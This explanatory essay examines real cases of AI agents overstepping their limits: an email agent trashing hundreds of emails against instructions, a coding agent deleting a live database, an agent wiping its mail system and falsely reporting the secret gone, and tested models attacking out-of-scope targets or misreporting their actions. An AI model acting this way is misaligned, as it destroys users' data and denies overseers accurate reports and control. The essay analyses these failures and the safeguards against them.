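In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a person's accounts and files. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

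Her real inbox was much larger. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, which its developers call compaction. Yue says compaction removed her instruction. The agent then trashed or archived hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut down the agent's processes.

If Yue is right, the agent lost track of its instructions, and the failure had little to do with its ability to foresee consequences. Her explanation is plausible but not certain. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, but she said she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued when she tried to stop it, although the software may not have passed her messages to the model in time.

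### Live data behind a test environment

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held the live database. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the database and its backups disappeared in nine seconds, and some rental companies couldn't find the bookings of customers who had come to pick up their cars.

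Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Jer Crane, the founder, says that his project settings included explicit safety rules. The agent's plan also depended on the unstated condition that nobody needed what was on the volume. The agent could have checked what the volume was connected to before acting. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that agents often don't understand the difference between staging and production, or misunderstand it.

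The same model had respected the unstated condition every time in Li and colleagues' paired questions, which presented it with a choice. In Crane's project, the agent had to identify the choice unprompted while doing another task.

### Why an apology is weak evidence of foresight

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying," and said it had violated every principle it had been given. A model can write an apology like this whether or not it knew better before it acted. By then its input contains the outcome and usually an angry message from the user, which are enough to produce the text.

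We can put this in terms of probability. Let F be the hypothesis that the agent foresaw the damage. After an apology, the odds of F are

odds before × P(apology | F) / P(apology | not F).

A model trained on human approval will apologise to an upset user almost every time. If it apologises 95% of the time both when it foresaw the damage and when it didn't, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the apology is no evidence of whether it foresaw the damage.

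The agents' apologies are also weak evidence of what they understood when they acted. Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act without approval. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it answered, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. If compaction had removed the instruction, the agent couldn't have remembered it while deleting the emails, but it could have taken the rule from her question. The PocketOS agent said, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it," which, taken literally, denies any foresight.

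The apologies do show that the models could recognise the mistake once someone laid out the facts, so these may have been elicitation failures. To find out, we would need something the agent wrote before it acted, such as its reasoning or a statement of what the command would delete.

Yue's agent also promised that it wouldn't happen again and saved the approval rule to its memory. That promise is only as reliable as the software's method of putting the rule back into the model's input.

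### Destroying a mail system to protect a secret

A record from before the action does exist for an agent called Ash. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated machines and gave them email accounts, long-term memory and wide control over their own systems. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

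One researcher, who wasn't Ash's owner, asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and it agreed. After Ash revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its mail set-up and lost access to its email, and its owner had to reinstall the set-up by hand.

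Ash reported that the secret was gone, but it had deleted only the software and settings on its own machine, and its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The next day, Ash claimed in a post on a social network for agents that "Nuclear options work".

The reset was far out of proportion to its purpose, and it failed. Shapira and colleagues note that Ash could simply have asked the researcher to change her password. They compare the case to the frame problem. Like Dennett's first robot, Ash didn't work out what else would change when it wiped the mail system.

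The comparison fits Ash's failure to see that the email was stored elsewhere, but it fits the damage less well. Ash called the step "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, so it had some representation of how drastic the step was. However, it asked permission from the person who wanted the email gone, and the mail system belonged to someone else. An agent can foresee a loss and still give it no weight because the person who will suffer it isn't in the conversation.

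Shapira and colleagues found a similar lack of proportion in other cases. Agents turned short requests into background processes with no end point and then reported success. One agent, which had published researchers' names without consent, offered greater amends each time a researcher rejected its previous offer, and eventually agreed to leave the server. But another agent kept refusing to edit stored emails directly, although it was technically able to.

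The researchers describe the problem with a six-level scale of autonomy. At level 2, a system can carry out well-defined subtasks on its own. At level 3, it also recognises when a situation is beyond its competence and hands over to a person. They judge that the agents had a level 2 understanding of their situation but took actions suited to level 4. They didn't try to estimate how often this leads to harm, because one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists.

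### Measured rates of destruction and overreach

Developers have begun to measure how often models take destructive actions in tests. OpenAI's system cards for its Codex models, which write software, include a section on avoiding "data-destructive actions". OpenAI trained the models not to undo the user's edits and reinforced this with instructions in the prompt. The share of tests in which the models avoided destroying data rose from 66% to 76% across earlier generations, and it was higher still for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026.

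An agent that scores 76% will destroy something about three times a year if it meets a situation like those in the test once a month (12 × 0.24 ≈ 2.9). But such a test has to use situations where a destructive action is likely, and most working days may contain none. The training also targeted only one kind of damage, so a model that has learned to leave a user's edits alone may still delete the wrong storage volume.

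Overreach, which means going beyond what the user has authorised, is a wider category. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden systems in OpenAI's test with planted answers, which OpenAI designed after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra did much worse when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software that the target relies on. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore looks far safer than Sol on one test of overreach and more dangerous on the other. Part of the reason for Astra's higher rate may be that it is better at hacking, since the figures count only completed attacks.

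### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of the model's results in internal tests. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, and it used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

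The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The two are hard to separate because an error message can come from either a fault that the user would like the agent to work around or a deliberate limit.

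The press reports give no failure rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much worse the model was. But the decision does show that models don't automatically get better at staying within scope with each version. The model's inaccurate reports of its actions are as serious as the overreach, because a user who doesn't know what an agent has done can't undo it.

### Permissions, backups and human error

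Some engineers think agents get too much of the blame. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls the deletions failures of tools and argues that people should be able to safely delegate a database to an agent. He works for Prisma, which sells database tools, but the details of the cases largely support him.

| Case | What allowed the action | What happened to the data |
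|---|---|---|
| Replit | An agent for development work could reach the live database | Lemkin recovered it |
| OpenClaw | The need for approval existed only as an instruction to the model | The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails |
| PocketOS | A stored access key covered the whole account, and deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect immediately | Railway recovered it |
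| Ash | The agent could reset its mail system but had no tool to delete one email | The secret survived, and the owner had to reinstall the mail system |

Crane had also misjudged the consequences of storing the access key. His company had created it to manage web addresses, and he says in a passage quoted by The Daily WTF that he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete live data. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has since extended this to deletions made through its API. Replit responded to Lemkin's case by separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

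People also delete live databases by mistake. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was trying to repair a secondary copy of its database and deleted data from the primary one. The company lost about six hours of data because its backups hadn't been working. The engineer confused two systems that looked alike, much as the PocketOS agent did, and better safeguards would have protected both companies.

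But safeguards explain the size of a loss better than they explain the action that caused it. The expected loss on a task is roughly

d × g × (1 − u) × L,

where d is the chance that the agent attempts a wrong deletion, g the chance that its permissions allow it, u the chance that somebody can undo it and L the value of the data. Suppose that d is 1 in 1,000 and the data is worth $100,000. With full permissions and no undo, the expected loss is $100 per task. If narrower permissions block nine attempts in ten and a delay makes 95% of the rest reversible, it falls to 50 cents. The agent is just as likely to misjudge the situation as before.

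A delay works well for deletions, but messages cannot be undone once people have read them. According to The Daily Star, Bloomberg reported that another OpenClaw agent had sent more than 500 unsolicited messages from its user's account. Human supervision can also be too slow. When an agent in training at OpenAI got past its network restrictions on 20 September, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. If an action is both quick and irreversible, either the software has to require approval first or the agent has to foresee the result.

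### The runs that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often agents cause such damage, because nobody has published the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. If people start a million agent runs a day, there will be ten such losses a day if one run in 100,000 destroys something valuable, and a thousand if one in 1,000 does. A handful of famous cases is compatible with either rate, since most people who lose data don't make the news. Lemkin was documenting his experiment in public. Yue's post attracted close to 10 million views, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, partly because her job is AI safety. Retelling also exaggerates the damage. A speaker at the conference Ahmed describes said the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", but the agent's own message mentioned hundreds of emails, some of which it had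 only archived.

A user's own record of uneventful runs can also mislead. If an agent has completed n runs without an accident, the highest failure rate p consistent with that record at the 95% confidence level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 30 accident-free runs on a test inbox, the failure rate could still be about 10%. This estimate also assumes that later runs resemble the earlier ones. Yue's test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of success with it did not test the step she thinks went wrong.

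Hosting companies could supply some of the missing numbers. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions agents request and how many of those deletions customers reverse.
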